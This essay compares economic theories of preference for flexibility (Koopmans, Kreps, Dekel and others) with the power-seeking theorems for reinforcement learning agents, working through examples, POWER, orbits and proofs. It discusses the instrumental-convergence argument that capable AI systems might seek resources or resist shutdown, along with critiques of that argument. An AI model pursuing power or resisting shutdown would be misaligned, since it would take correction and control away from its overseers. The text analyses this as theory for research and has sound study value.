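# Power-seeking theorems and the economics of keeping options open

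## Two theories about the value of having options

Economists and AI researchers have each built a mathematical theory of why an agent might want to keep its options open. In the older, economic theory, a person chooses now between menus, which are sets of options from which they will later pick one. Some people prefer larger menus even though they will use only one item, and economists have shown that such a person can behave as if unsure of their own future tastes. The AI theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Researchers have proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, for most goals an agent could have, it is best to avoid moves that shut off later choices. They call this power-seeking, and some of them take it as support for the worry that capable AI systems would resist being switched off whatever their goals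 were.

The arithmetic behind the two theories is close enough that one small example serves for both.

### Three prizes and two menus

Suppose there are three prizes, a, b and c, worth 3, 2 and 1 in an unknown order, with all six orders equally likely. The menu {a} contains only prize a. The menu {b, c} lets its holder learn the values and then take the better of b and c.

| Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Best prize in {b, c} | Menu with the top prize |
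|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | {a} |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | {a} |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | {b, c} |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | {b, c} |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | {b, c} |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | {b, c} |

The larger menu holds the best prize in four of the six orders. Its best prize is worth an average of 16/6, or about 2.67, compared with 2 for prize a.

The power-seeking theorems establish facts like the count of four in six. If each row is a different goal that an agent might have, {b, c} is the right menu for two thirds of the goals. An economist would compare the averages instead. Someone who must choose a menu today and will learn the values only afterwards expects to do 0.67 better with {b, c}, and that gain is the value of flexibility.

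In the AI literature, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example with the same structure, taken from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once to a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The paper assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in every possible order. Death is the best ending in two of the six assignments, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. These counts are the same as with the prizes because they depend only on the ranking. The averages do change with the numbers, and the better fruit is now worth 8.33 on average, compared with 5 for death.

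Economists usually begin with an easier comparison, between a menu and a part of it. However likely each order is, adding c to the menu {b} never makes it worse for someone who is free to ignore c, and in three of the six orders it makes it better. Neither {a} nor {b, c} contains the other, so which is worth more on average depends on how likely each order is. If a were worth 3 with a probability of 90 per cent, and 2 or 1 with 5 per cent each, then {a} would be worth 2.85 on average and {b, c} only 2.1. The larger menu's advantage in the table therefore depends on the assumption that nothing favours a in advance, and much of the dispute over the power-seeking theorems is about whether that assumption is justified for real agents.

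### The vocabulary of the two theories

In decision theory, an outcome is one way things can end up; here the outcomes are the three prizes. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a coin toss between b and c. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. If b has utility 3 and c has utility 1, the coin toss has an expected utility of 2.

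The coin toss also shows that the larger menu is worth 0.67 more only because its holder knows the values when choosing. If the holder had to pick between b and c without knowing them, the menu {b, c} would be worth exactly 2 on average over the six orders, the same as {a}.

A sequence of choices is usually drawn as a decision tree, a branching diagram in which some forks are choices and others are chance events. The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses such trees to define power for artificial agents in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). In the paper, a strategy is a plan for every choice in the tree, and each strategy produces one lottery over the final outcomes. Each branch therefore offers a set of lotteries, one for each plan the agent could follow from there. An agent that maximises expected utility enters the branch whose set contains the lottery it ranks highest.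 In this sense a branch is a menu, which is the main link between the economics and the AI theory.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent in reinforcement learning as whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment as everything outside it. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a new state follows. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and it represents the agent's goal because the agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can. The discount rate is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. At a discount rate of one half, a reward on the next step counts half as much as one now. A high rate therefore means patience here, although economists tend to use the term the other way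 round. A Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, rewards, discount rate, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

The three prizes fit into this form. From a starting state, one action leads to prize a, where the agent stays for good and collects a's value at every step. The other action leads to a waiting state with no reward, and from there the agent goes to b or c and stays. Waiting delays the reward by one step, so the detour is worth taking only if the better of b and c, multiplied by the discount rate, exceeds a. Options that the agent can use only later are therefore less useful to an impatient agent. At a discount rate of 0.9, the detour is worth taking in the same four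 orders as before. At 0.5, it is worth taking only in the two orders where a is worth 1, and below one third it is never worth taking.

Alexander Turner, the researcher behind most of the power-seeking theorems, used almost this layout to introduce them in a LessWrong forum post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (MDP is short for Markov decision process). His prizes were candy, available at once, and chocolate or a hug, available after a wait. In his version, though, the waiting state had its own random reward, drawn in the same way as the others. An agent that cares almost nothing for the future then chooses to wait for half of the reward functions, and the share rises to two thirds as the discount rate approaches 1. It never drops below half, because the waiting state's reward is as likely to be high as any other. If the waiting state's reward is always zero, the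 share can fall to zero.

Turner's version, unlike the unpaid wait, assumes an exchangeable distribution over reward functions, meaning one that stays the same when the states swap labels and so favours no state in advance. Tarsney, who calls such distributions symmetric, defends the assumption as a way to represent ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no grounds to think it more likely to value one outcome than another. What the assumption can tell us about AI systems that people train for particular purposes is a separate question, since developers don't pick those systems' goals at random.

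### From Koopmans to the power-seeking theorems

The economic theory began with a problem about planning. The economist Tjalling Koopmans wanted to describe preferences over consumption far into the future without assuming that people already know what they will want by then. His discussion paper of December 1962, *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, appeared in a book two years later. Koopmans described that paper as an attempt to formalise "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences" in his contribution to the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. He wrote that further analysis would have to show whether the idea was workable.

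In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps studied people who rank every menu at least as high as each of its subsets and who may prefer the union of two menus to either alone. He proved that such choices can be explained as those of someone uncertain about their future tastes. Later economists extended the idea to problems with many periods, such as deciding each year how much to save. In *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, Krishna and Sadowski write the value of a menu as a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a position today in terms of the value of the positions it leads to tomorrow. Researchers solve Markov decision processes with the same type of equation, so this work brought the economics much closer to the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

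The AI theory started from informal argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

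In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining any of several instrumental values, meaning things worth having as a means to something else, "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. He discusses five kinds: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

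Omohundro and Bostrom made little explicit use of the concept of power. Tarsney observes that later writers grouped resources, information and staying alive under that heading because they all add to an agent's ability to get what it wants, whatever that is. This grouping made a mathematical treatment possible. Starting in December 2019, Turner and several co-authors published a series of theorems about power, which they measured by how well an agent could do across many reward functions. They showed that optimal policies keep options open under most of these functions. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the results to agents that do not choose optimally.

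The reception has been mixed, and Turner is one of the sharper critics. In May 2023 he added a note to the LessWrong post calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He complained that the post gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Tarsney finds an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals.

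A different objection concerns the word "implying" in Bostrom's thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that predictions of catastrophe would need a still stronger thesis, that agents will pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. The three-prize example lends some support to his distinction. Four of the six orders favour the larger menu, but predicting behaviour from this requires assuming that the agent cares only about the prizes and that agents' goals are spread evenly over the six orders.

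### Shared assumptions and missing costs

Both theories assume that somebody does not know which option will turn out best, and that whoever finally chooses does know and chooses well. They differ in who lacks this knowledge. Kreps's person acts as if unsure of their own later tastes, and so has a reason to want {b, c}. The agent in Turner's theorems knows its reward function from the start. If it ranks a first, it takes {a} without regret and never values {b, c} at 2.67. That figure is an average over agents, and only an outside observer who does not know the agent's goal has reason to compute it.

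The two theories also differ in how they treat the time, effort and money needed to have options, some of which only the economics counts. In 2012 Bostrom noted that an agent may prefer less knowledge if acquiring it takes too much time and effort. His example was the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has fixed itself to a rock and has less to think about. He also allowed that agents that can't expand without using a lot of resources may find gathering more a poor investment. Such burdens are hard to include in the power-seeking theorems, which rely on symmetry. Discounting accounts for delay, but a fee that applies only to the larger menu makes some states worse than others in advance, much as the unpaid wait did, so the distribution over reward functions is no longer exchangeable.

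A fee can make the two measures in the example disagree. Suppose the menu {b, c} costs 0.8 to enter. Its average value is then 1.87, less than the 2 that {a} offers for free, so a person who has yet to learn the values should turn it down. But in the four orders where {b, c} contains the top prize, it still yields 2.2 after the fee, which is more than a is worth in any of them. So four out of six agents who already know what they want would pay the fee.

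## Kreps's theorem on preference for flexibility

Kreps started with only a finite list of items and a person's ranking of every menu that one could make from them. He assumed no probabilities and no utility function, and he left the later choice from the menu out of the model, so he had to derive everything from the ranking.

People who know their own tastes value a menu exactly as much as its best item. *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications* (Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, 2022) gives the example of a shopper who has settled on one model of Canon camera and finds all the shops that stock it equally good. Condition (1.2) in Kreps's paper states that if menu x is at least as good as menu x′, then x is exactly as good as x and x′ combined. The best item in the combined menu is already in x, so x′ adds nothing. Kreps called people who satisfy this condition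 "strategically rational".

### Steak, chicken and two axioms

Kreps gives the example of a person who breaks condition (1.2) when choosing a menu for a later meal. The menu {steak} is worth 0.9 to this person, {chicken} is worth 0.1, and a menu with both is worth 1. Since {steak} is better than {chicken}, condition (1.2) would make the combined menu worth only 0.9. The extra 0.1 makes sense if the person expects a 90 per cent chance of wanting steak and a 10 per cent chance of wanting chicken, and counts getting the dish they want as 1 and the other dish as 0.

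To allow for such people, Kreps replaced condition (1.2) with two weaker axioms. The flexibility axiom, (1.3), requires a menu to be at least as good as each of its subsets. The other axiom, (1.5), requires that if adding certain items to a menu has no value, then adding them to any larger menu that contains the original also has no value.

Suppose soup adds nothing to the menu {steak}. The person then expects never to want soup more than steak. Adding chicken does not change that, so soup should add nothing to {steak, chicken} either. Someone who valued soup only when chicken was also available would violate the axiom. The person gets only one dish, but this preference might be reasonable if they could order both soup and chicken.

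Kreps's Theorem 1 states that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when a particular formula can reproduce it. The formula uses a finite set of states s₁ to sₙ, and a utility for each item in each state. Write best(x, s) for the highest utility that any item in menu x has in state s. The value of the menu is then

V(x) = best(x, s₁) + best(x, s₂) + … + best(x, sₙ),

and the person prefers menus with higher values. Each state stands for a taste that the person might turn out to have. For the meal, two states are enough. In one, steak has utility 0.9 and chicken 0; in the other, steak has utility 0 and chicken 0.1. The menu with both dishes gets 0.9 from the first state and 0.1 from the second, which makes 1.

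Anyone who follows the formula satisfies the axioms. Adding items to a menu never lowers the best utility available in any state, so a larger menu is never worse. If an addition leaves the sum unchanged, it must leave every term unchanged, since no term can fall. The added items therefore don't beat the best item already on the menu in any state, and they won't beat the best item on a larger menu that contains it either. More surprisingly, the converse also holds. For any ranking that satisfies the two axioms, one can construct a set of possible tastes that explains it.

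### How the proof finds the tastes

The proof relies on a relation that Kreps called domination. A menu x dominates x′ if adding x′ to x does not increase x's value. Domination is stronger than preference. The person in the example prefers {steak} to {chicken}, but {steak} does not dominate {chicken}, because adding chicken raises the menu's value from 0.9 to 1.

For each menu x, let f(x) be the set of all items that x dominates. The axiom on worthless additions implies that x dominates the whole set. If neither soup nor salad adds anything to {steak}, then soup still adds nothing once salad is there, so adding both is worthless too. Hence f(x) is the largest set that x dominates, and the person is indifferent between x and f(x).

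Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique point out that f is a closure operator. It never removes items from a menu, applying it again changes nothing, and adding items to a menu never removes any from its f. Their example compares two people, Alice and Bob, and we can replace its abstract items with the dishes. Alice knows she will rank steak first, chicken second and soup last, so for her f({steak}) contains all three dishes. Bob knows soup will come last but is unsure whether he will rank steak or chicken first. For him f({steak}) is {steak, soup}, which leaves out chicken because he might turn out to prefer it.

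A menu is closed if every item not on it would add something to it. Bob's closed menus are {soup}, {steak, soup}, {chicken, soup} and the full menu. Each closed menu except the full one defines a possible taste for anything missing from it. {steak, soup} gives a taste for chicken, {chicken, soup} gives a taste for steak, and {soup} gives a taste for either steak or chicken. If two menus satisfy the same tastes, they have the same f, and Bob is indifferent between them. If one menu satisfies all the tastes that another does and at least one more, Bob strictly prefers it.

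That leaves menus that satisfy different tastes, such as {steak} and {chicken}. To order them correctly, we have to give each taste a weight, which is the utility of satisfying it. Suppose we first represent Bob's ranking by assigning 0 to {soup}, 0.3 to {chicken}, 0.4 to {steak} and 1 to the full menu. The menu {steak} falls 0.6 short of the full menu because it doesn't satisfy the taste for chicken, so that taste must have a weight of 0.6. Likewise, the taste for steak must have a weight of 0.7. The menu {soup} satisfies neither of these tastes, nor the taste for anything but soup, and it falls 1 short of the full menu, so the three weights must add up to 1. The taste for anything but soup would then need a weight of −0.3, but the formula doesn't allow negative weights.

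But Bob has told us only the order of the menus, so we can change the numbers as long as the order stays the same. If we give {soup} the number −1, it falls 2 short of the full menu, and the troublesome taste gets a weight of 0.7. The formula now gives {soup} a value of 0, {chicken} 1.3, {steak} 1.4 and the full menu 2, which is the right order. This works for any finite ranking that satisfies the axioms, because every weight is positive if the numbers drop fast enough as the menus get worse. The general method for finding such weights is conjugate Möbius inversion. *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring, 1999) used it to study people whose menus depend on uncertain events.

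### Diminishing returns to options

Under Kreps's formula, a new option is worth less the more options the person already has. It adds value only in states where it beats the best item already on the menu, and only by the difference between the two. As the menu grows, the best item in each state gets better, so it is harder to beat.

With the three prizes of unknown value, adding a second prize to a menu raises the menu's average value by 0.67, and adding the third raises it by only 0.33. Mathematicians call a function with such diminishing gains submodular.

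The sizes of these gains, however, depend on which numbers we use to describe the ranking. In the first set of numbers for Bob, chicken added 0.3 to {soup} and 0.6 to {steak, soup}, so its value went up as the menu grew. In the second set, which describes the same ranking, it added 1.3 and 0.6, so its value went down. Kreps's theorem shows that we can always describe such a person as having diminishing returns, but the ranking alone cannot show that the description is correct. The ranking does reveal the extreme case covered by the axiom on worthless additions.

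### What a ranking of menus leaves open

The theorem shows that the person acts as if they might have these tastes. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, object that Kreps's theory also fits a person who likes larger menus, whatever they contain. Such a person satisfies both axioms, since every addition makes the menu larger and so is never worthless to them. The formula still represents this person as having uncertain tastes, and the model can't be used to check whether those tastes are real because it leaves out the later choice from the menu.

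Even if we take the tastes seriously, we cannot work out what they are from the ranking. Take someone who ranks menus of the prizes a, b and c only by how many prizes they contain. We could describe them with three equally weighted tastes, each of which values one prize at 1 and the others at 0, so that menus of one, two and three prizes are worth 1, 2 and 3. We could also use six tastes, one for each way of assigning the values 3, 2 and 1 to the prizes, which give averages of 2, 2.67 and 3. The two descriptions have no taste in common, since every taste in the first is indifferent between two prizes and no taste in the second is. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini used an example of this kind to argue that Kreps's states were a poor guide to what a person thinks might happen.

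Another problem is that Kreps's formula doesn't determine how likely each state is. It contains no probabilities, and although one can split each utility into a probability and an intensity (how much the person cares about getting the right dish in that state), there are many ways to do so. The following three splits all give the menus in Kreps's example their values of 0.9, 0.1 and 1.

| Probability of wanting steak | Utility of steak when wanted | Probability of wanting chicken | Utility of chicken when wanted |
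|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 0.11 |

In the last row, the person will nearly always want chicken, but cares so much about steak on the rare occasions when they want it that {steak} is still the better menu. Their choice of menu is therefore almost useless for predicting what they will order. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, calls this the "fundamental indeterminacy" of Kreps's model. The person still prefers flexibility in every row, since both dishes together beat either alone, but we can't infer from the strength of that preference how likely each taste is.

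### Menus of lotteries

Dekel and his co-authors removed the ambiguity about which tastes a person has by letting menus contain lotteries. They assumed that the person will rank lotteries by expected utility, whatever taste they end up with. One can then ask questions that distinguish between the two descriptions of the person who ranks menus by length.

Suppose a menu contains prize a and a coin toss between b and c, and we add a coin toss between a and b. With the three tastes that each care about one prize, the addition has no value. If a is the favourite, the person takes a. If b or c is the favourite, the old toss already gives a one-half chance of it, and the new toss gives no more. With the six orders, the new toss helps only when b is worth 3, a is worth 2 and c is worth 1. It is then worth 2.5, while prize a and the old toss are each worth 2. This raises the average value of the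 menu from 2.5 to about 2.58. The two descriptions therefore disagree about whether the new toss adds value, even though they agree about every menu of sure prizes.

The proof that such tests always work is geometric. With three prizes, we can draw all the lotteries as points in a triangle. For an expected-utility taste, lotteries that are equally good lie on the same straight line, and all these lines are parallel. We then build a menu whose edges are such lines, one for each taste in either of two rival descriptions. If we push out only the edge for one taste, some new lotteries are better than the best in the original menu by that taste, but none are by any other taste. A person therefore has that taste exactly when they value some enlargement of this kind.

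This result needs only mild assumptions. Dekel and colleagues assume that the person's ranking of menus is continuous and non-trivial, and that the person is indifferent to an extra chance to randomise among the items on a menu. If such a ranking can be described with finitely many expected-utility tastes, every description of that kind uses the same tastes. Dekel and colleagues also allow people to prefer smaller menus, for example because they fear temptation. If the person never prefers a smaller menu and satisfies a weak form of the independence axiom, no other description in Kreps's style uses fewer tastes than the expected-utility one.

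The full independence axiom goes further, requiring that if one menu is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third menu. This fixes the scale on which menus are valued, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, so the gains from adding options can be compared and diminishing returns can be tested. If returns diminish, a person facing a coin toss between a small menu and a larger one that contains it should like adding a new option to the small menu at least as much as adding it to the large one.

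Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) corrected mistakes in the 2001 paper, one of which bears on Kreps. The original weak independence axiom covered only additions that are worth something, but it was thought to imply Kreps's axiom on worthless additions. Jacob Sagi supplied a ranking that satisfies the original axioms but lacks the promised representation. It multiplies the best utilities under two tastes instead of adding them. Suppose prizes a, b and c have utilities 0, 0 and 2 under one taste, and 0, 1 and 2 under the other. Adding b to {a} leaves the product at zero. But if the menu also contains a lottery with a one-quarter chance of c and otherwise a, adding b raises the product from 0.25 to 0.5. So b is worthless to the small menu but valuable to the larger one, which Kreps's axiom rules out. The corrected axiom covers worthless additions too. The corrigendum also strengthened the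 continuity axiom for the additive formula, though this is not needed for people who never prefer a smaller menu.

Choices between menus of lotteries still do not reveal probabilities. If we double the utilities in one state and halve its probability, every menu keeps its value. Dekel and colleagues suggested measuring utilities in money. If someone is unsure what they will want to eat but knows that money will matter equally to them in every state, then their willingness to trade food for money shows how intense each taste is, and the remaining differences must come from probability. Dekel and colleagues only sketched this idea and left the axioms it would require to later researchers.

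### Recovering beliefs from further choices

Sadowski looked for a yardstick in public events. His example is a retailer who signs a contract today for tomorrow's order. Tomorrow she will know whether demand is high or low, but her supplier won't, so the contract can't depend on demand. Consumer confidence is public, however, so the contract can offer her one menu of quantities if confidence is high and another if it is low.

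Suppose that high and low confidence are equally likely, and that one lottery on the menu is useful to her only if demand is high. If raising her chance of getting the large quantity from this lottery by 10 percentage points when confidence is high is worth as much to her as raising it by 30 points when confidence is low, then she must think high demand three times as likely in the first case as in the second. How much she cares about high demand doesn't affect this ratio, because it is the same in both cases. Suppose a similar comparison shows that she thinks low demand one third as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. The only beliefs that fit both comparisons are that high demand has a probability of 75 per cent when confidence is high and 25 per cent when it is low.

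The method fails if she learns nothing about demand from confidence, since all the ratios are then 1. Sadowski proved that, in general, beliefs are unique exactly when the public events shift them in as many independent ways as there are tastes. He also had to assume that an event changes only the probability of each taste, not its intensity. Choices between contracts can't test this assumption, because any ranking of contracts that fits a model in which both change also fits a model in which only the probabilities do. Sadowski acknowledges that a person's true intensities might violate the assumption.

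A more direct approach is to watch what people eventually pick. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combined a ranking of menus with data on how often the person later chooses each item from a menu. The ranking alone cannot distinguish a likely taste from an intense one, and the later choices alone show only how often each taste occurs. Together they identify both the likelihood and the intensity of each taste. If the person in Kreps's example orders steak from the full menu nine times out of ten, the first row of the table is right and the two tastes are equally intense. If they order it half the time, the second row is right, and getting steak when they want it matters nine times as much as getting chicken when they want chicken.

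Recent work on other motives has followed the same pattern. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, Cheung and Wang (2026) study people, such as doctors, who may avoid having some options because they expect others to judge their decisions with hindsight. These people's choices of menu establish only the least information and sensitivity to scrutiny that could explain those choices. Adding data on their later choices determines both exactly.

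Inferring probabilities from later choices in this way assumes that people correctly foresee their own tastes when they choose a menu. Ahn and Sarver show that this requires two things. If adding an item makes a menu strictly better for someone, they must sometimes choose that item. Conversely, if they sometimes choose an item, and not merely to break a tie, adding it must have made the menu better. A diner who sees no value in having chicken on the menu but orders it one time in ten has overlooked a taste. A diner who prefers a menu with chicken but never orders it seems to enjoy having the choice for its own sake, which is the case that worried Kraus and Sagi. The test is hard to run because it needs many observations of someone whose view of the future stays the same, and a diner who is surprised to want chicken will probably remember it when next choosing a restaurant.

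## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) start from an agent's goals, whereas Kreps worked back from a person's choices to tastes that could explain them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they fix an environment, consider the reward functions an agent in it might have, and work out which actions are optimal for most of those functions.

The running example is an environment with eight states. From the start, the agent can go to the left side, the right side, or a terminal state, which it can never leave and which can stand for being shut down. Each side has an entrance hall and two rooms, which we'll call L1 and L2 on the left and R1 and R2 on the right.

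| State | Where the agent can be one step later |
|---|---|
| Start | Terminal state, left hall or right hall |
| Terminal state | Terminal state |
| Left hall | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| Right hall | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |

The two sides differ only in that the agent must leave L2 after one step but can stay in R2 forever, so it has all the same options on the right as on the left, plus one more. Turner and colleagues prove that going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left, although "at least as many" needs a careful definition when there are infinitely many reward functions.

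### Visit distributions

A visit distribution records how often a policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. If the discount rate γ is 0.5, being in a state now counts as 1 visit, being there on the next step as 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. The total across all states is always 1/(1 − γ), which here is 2.

From the terminal state, every policy has the same visit distribution, with 2 visits to that state. From L1, the agent can either stay, which gives 2 visits to L1, or alternate between L1 and L2, which gives 1.33 visits to L1 and 0.67 to L2. From R1, it can stay or alternate in the same way, with the same visit counts for R1 and R2, or it can move to R2 and stay there, which gives 1 visit to each.

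We find a policy's value by multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding the results. If L1 has a reward of 0.3 and L2 a reward of 0.9, staying in L1 is worth 0.6 and alternating is worth 1.

Some visit distributions are never the only best choice. An agent gains nothing by alternating between R1 and R2, because it would do at least as well by settling in whichever has the higher reward. Alternating between L1 and L2 can be the only best choice, since the agent cannot settle in L2. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is strictly better than all the others for some reward function and discount rate. The start has eleven visit distributions, but only five are non-dominated. One of these leads to the terminal state, and two go to each side. The other six never raise the best value the agent can attain.

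### Optimality probability and POWER

Suppose we draw the agent's reward function from some probability distribution. The optimality probability of an action is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it. If two actions tie for best, both count as optimal, so the actions' probabilities can add up to more than 1.

The rewards here are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the terminal state with the two halls, so each of the three actions has a one-third probability of being optimal. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward ignores the halls. For this agent, the probability of being optimal is about 47 per cent for going right, 29 per cent for going left, and 24 per cent for entering the terminal state. Going left is optimal slightly more often than entering the terminal state because alternating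 gives a higher average reward when L2 has a high reward.

POWER measures how well an optimal agent can do from a state, averaged over the reward functions. Write V\*(s) for the highest discounted reward that the agent can collect from state s, and R(s) for the reward in s itself. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor in front keeps POWER bounded as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the same scale as the reward for a single step. For independent uniform rewards, Turner and colleagues obtain the following values.

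| State | POWER | At γ = 0.5 | As γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| R1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the terminal state, the agent receives one random reward, which averages 1/2. From R1 it can settle in the better of two rooms, and the higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3. From L1 it can have the better of the two rooms only on every other step, and on the steps in between it has to take L1's reward, which averages 1/2.

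No state can have more POWER than the expected value of the highest reward in the environment, which is 8/9 for eight rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state reaches this limit if the agent can get from it to any state in one step and can stay wherever it goes. Turner and colleagues also prove that if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore gains or loses hardly any POWER by taking a step it can immediately undo.

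An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. This definition depends only on where the action leads, so the agent need not have any interest in POWER. An action that seeks more POWER than another can even be optimal less often than the other.

Both measures depend on the distribution we choose. If we are certain that the only reward is in the left hall, going left is optimal with probability 1. If we are certain that the only reward is in the terminal state, that state has the most POWER. To say that the right side offers more in general, we need a comparison that does not depend on one distribution.

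### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can make by rearranging its rewards among the states. If the reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the others, the orbit has eight members, one for each state. Going left is optimal for the three members that reward a state on the left, and going right is optimal for the three that reward a state on the right. Entering the terminal state is optimal for the one that rewards that state. For the member that rewards the start, all three actions are equally good.

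Thorstad gives a richer example, with a reward of 3 in the terminal state, 2 in each room on the left, 1 in each room on the right, and 0 elsewhere. This agent should enter the terminal state. If we swap the rewards of the terminal state and R2, the agent should go right at any discount rate above one third. The orbit has 1,680 members.

Turner and colleagues then define "most" by counting within each orbit. Going right, rather than left, is optimal for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour right as favour left. The definition leaves out members that favour neither. It also allows a tie, as in the orbit with a single reward, where three members favour each direction. "Most" therefore means at least half of the members that favour one direction over the other.

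The same definition applies to distributions, whose orbits we also get by relabelling the states. If we know the agent's reward function, the distribution puts all its probability on that function, so the theorems also cover individual reward functions. An exchangeable distribution, such as the one with independent uniform rewards, does not change when we relabel the states, so it is the only member of its orbit. An inequality that holds for most distributions must therefore hold for this one.

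Counting gives every member of an orbit the same weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others to arise in practice. They also point out that each of these majorities compares only two options. Most members of an orbit may give L1 more POWER than the terminal state, and most may give R1 more than L1, without most of them doing both.

### The swapping argument

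We can prove the claim about left and right without calculating any optimal policies. We swap the rewards of the two halls, those of L1 and R1, and those of L2 and R2, and leave the rewards of the start and terminal states unchanged. Suppose left was strictly better than right before the swap.

Every plan for the left has a counterpart on the right that visits the matching rooms at the same times. After the exchange, the best plan on the right is therefore worth at least as much as the best plan on the left was before. For the same reason, the best plan on the left is now worth no more than the best plan on the right used to be. This gives a chain of inequalities:

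new value of right ≥ old value of left > old value of right ≥ new value of left.

So the exchange turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Repeating the exchange restores the original function, so two different reward functions cannot turn into the same one. Each orbit therefore has at least as many members that favour right as favour left.

The argument does not work in reverse. Suppose L2 has a reward of 3, R2 has a reward of 2, and all other states have 0. At any discount rate above one half, the agent should go right, because it can collect 2 on every step there but 3 only on every other step on the left. After the exchange, the 3 is on the right and the 2 on the left, so the agent should still go right, which is the side with more options.

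The general proofs follow the same pattern, but use average values or probabilities instead of the value of the best plan. They require one set of options to contain a relabelled copy of another, which means that swapping pairs of states and leaving the rest alone turns the second set into part of the first.

### Two results for every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 gives a condition under which a state s has at least as much POWER as a state s′ for most bounded distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. The condition is that the visit distributions available from s include a relabelled copy of all the non-dominated ones from s′. If s also has a non-dominated visit distribution outside that copy, the reverse claim, that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most bounded reward distributions, is false at every rate strictly between 0 and 1. Both parts apply with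 R1 as s and L1 as s′. Matching the rooms as before gives the copy, and the agent at R1 can also move to R2 and stay there.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. It requires the set of visit distributions for policies that take a to contain a relabelled copy of the set for policies that take a′. The proposition has two conclusions, each with its own additional condition.

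If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most bounded distributions. If, from s, the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these actions, or an action with the same transition probabilities as one of them, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most distributions, bounded or not. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If a offers a visit distribution that is outside the copy and non-dominated among all those available from s, then at rates strictly between 0 and 1, neither conclusion holds with a and a′ swapped.

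The condition on optimality is needed because an optimal action has to beat every alternative. When we swap the left and right sides, the terminal state keeps its reward, so the third action's value doesn't change. If the third action also led into L1, the swap would change its value and the argument would fail.

Going right and going left from the start meet all these conditions. The results hold at any discount rate because matching plans reach matching states at the same time, so γ gives those states the same weight. But this need for matching times also makes the propositions hard to use, since even one extra step on one side can spoil the match.

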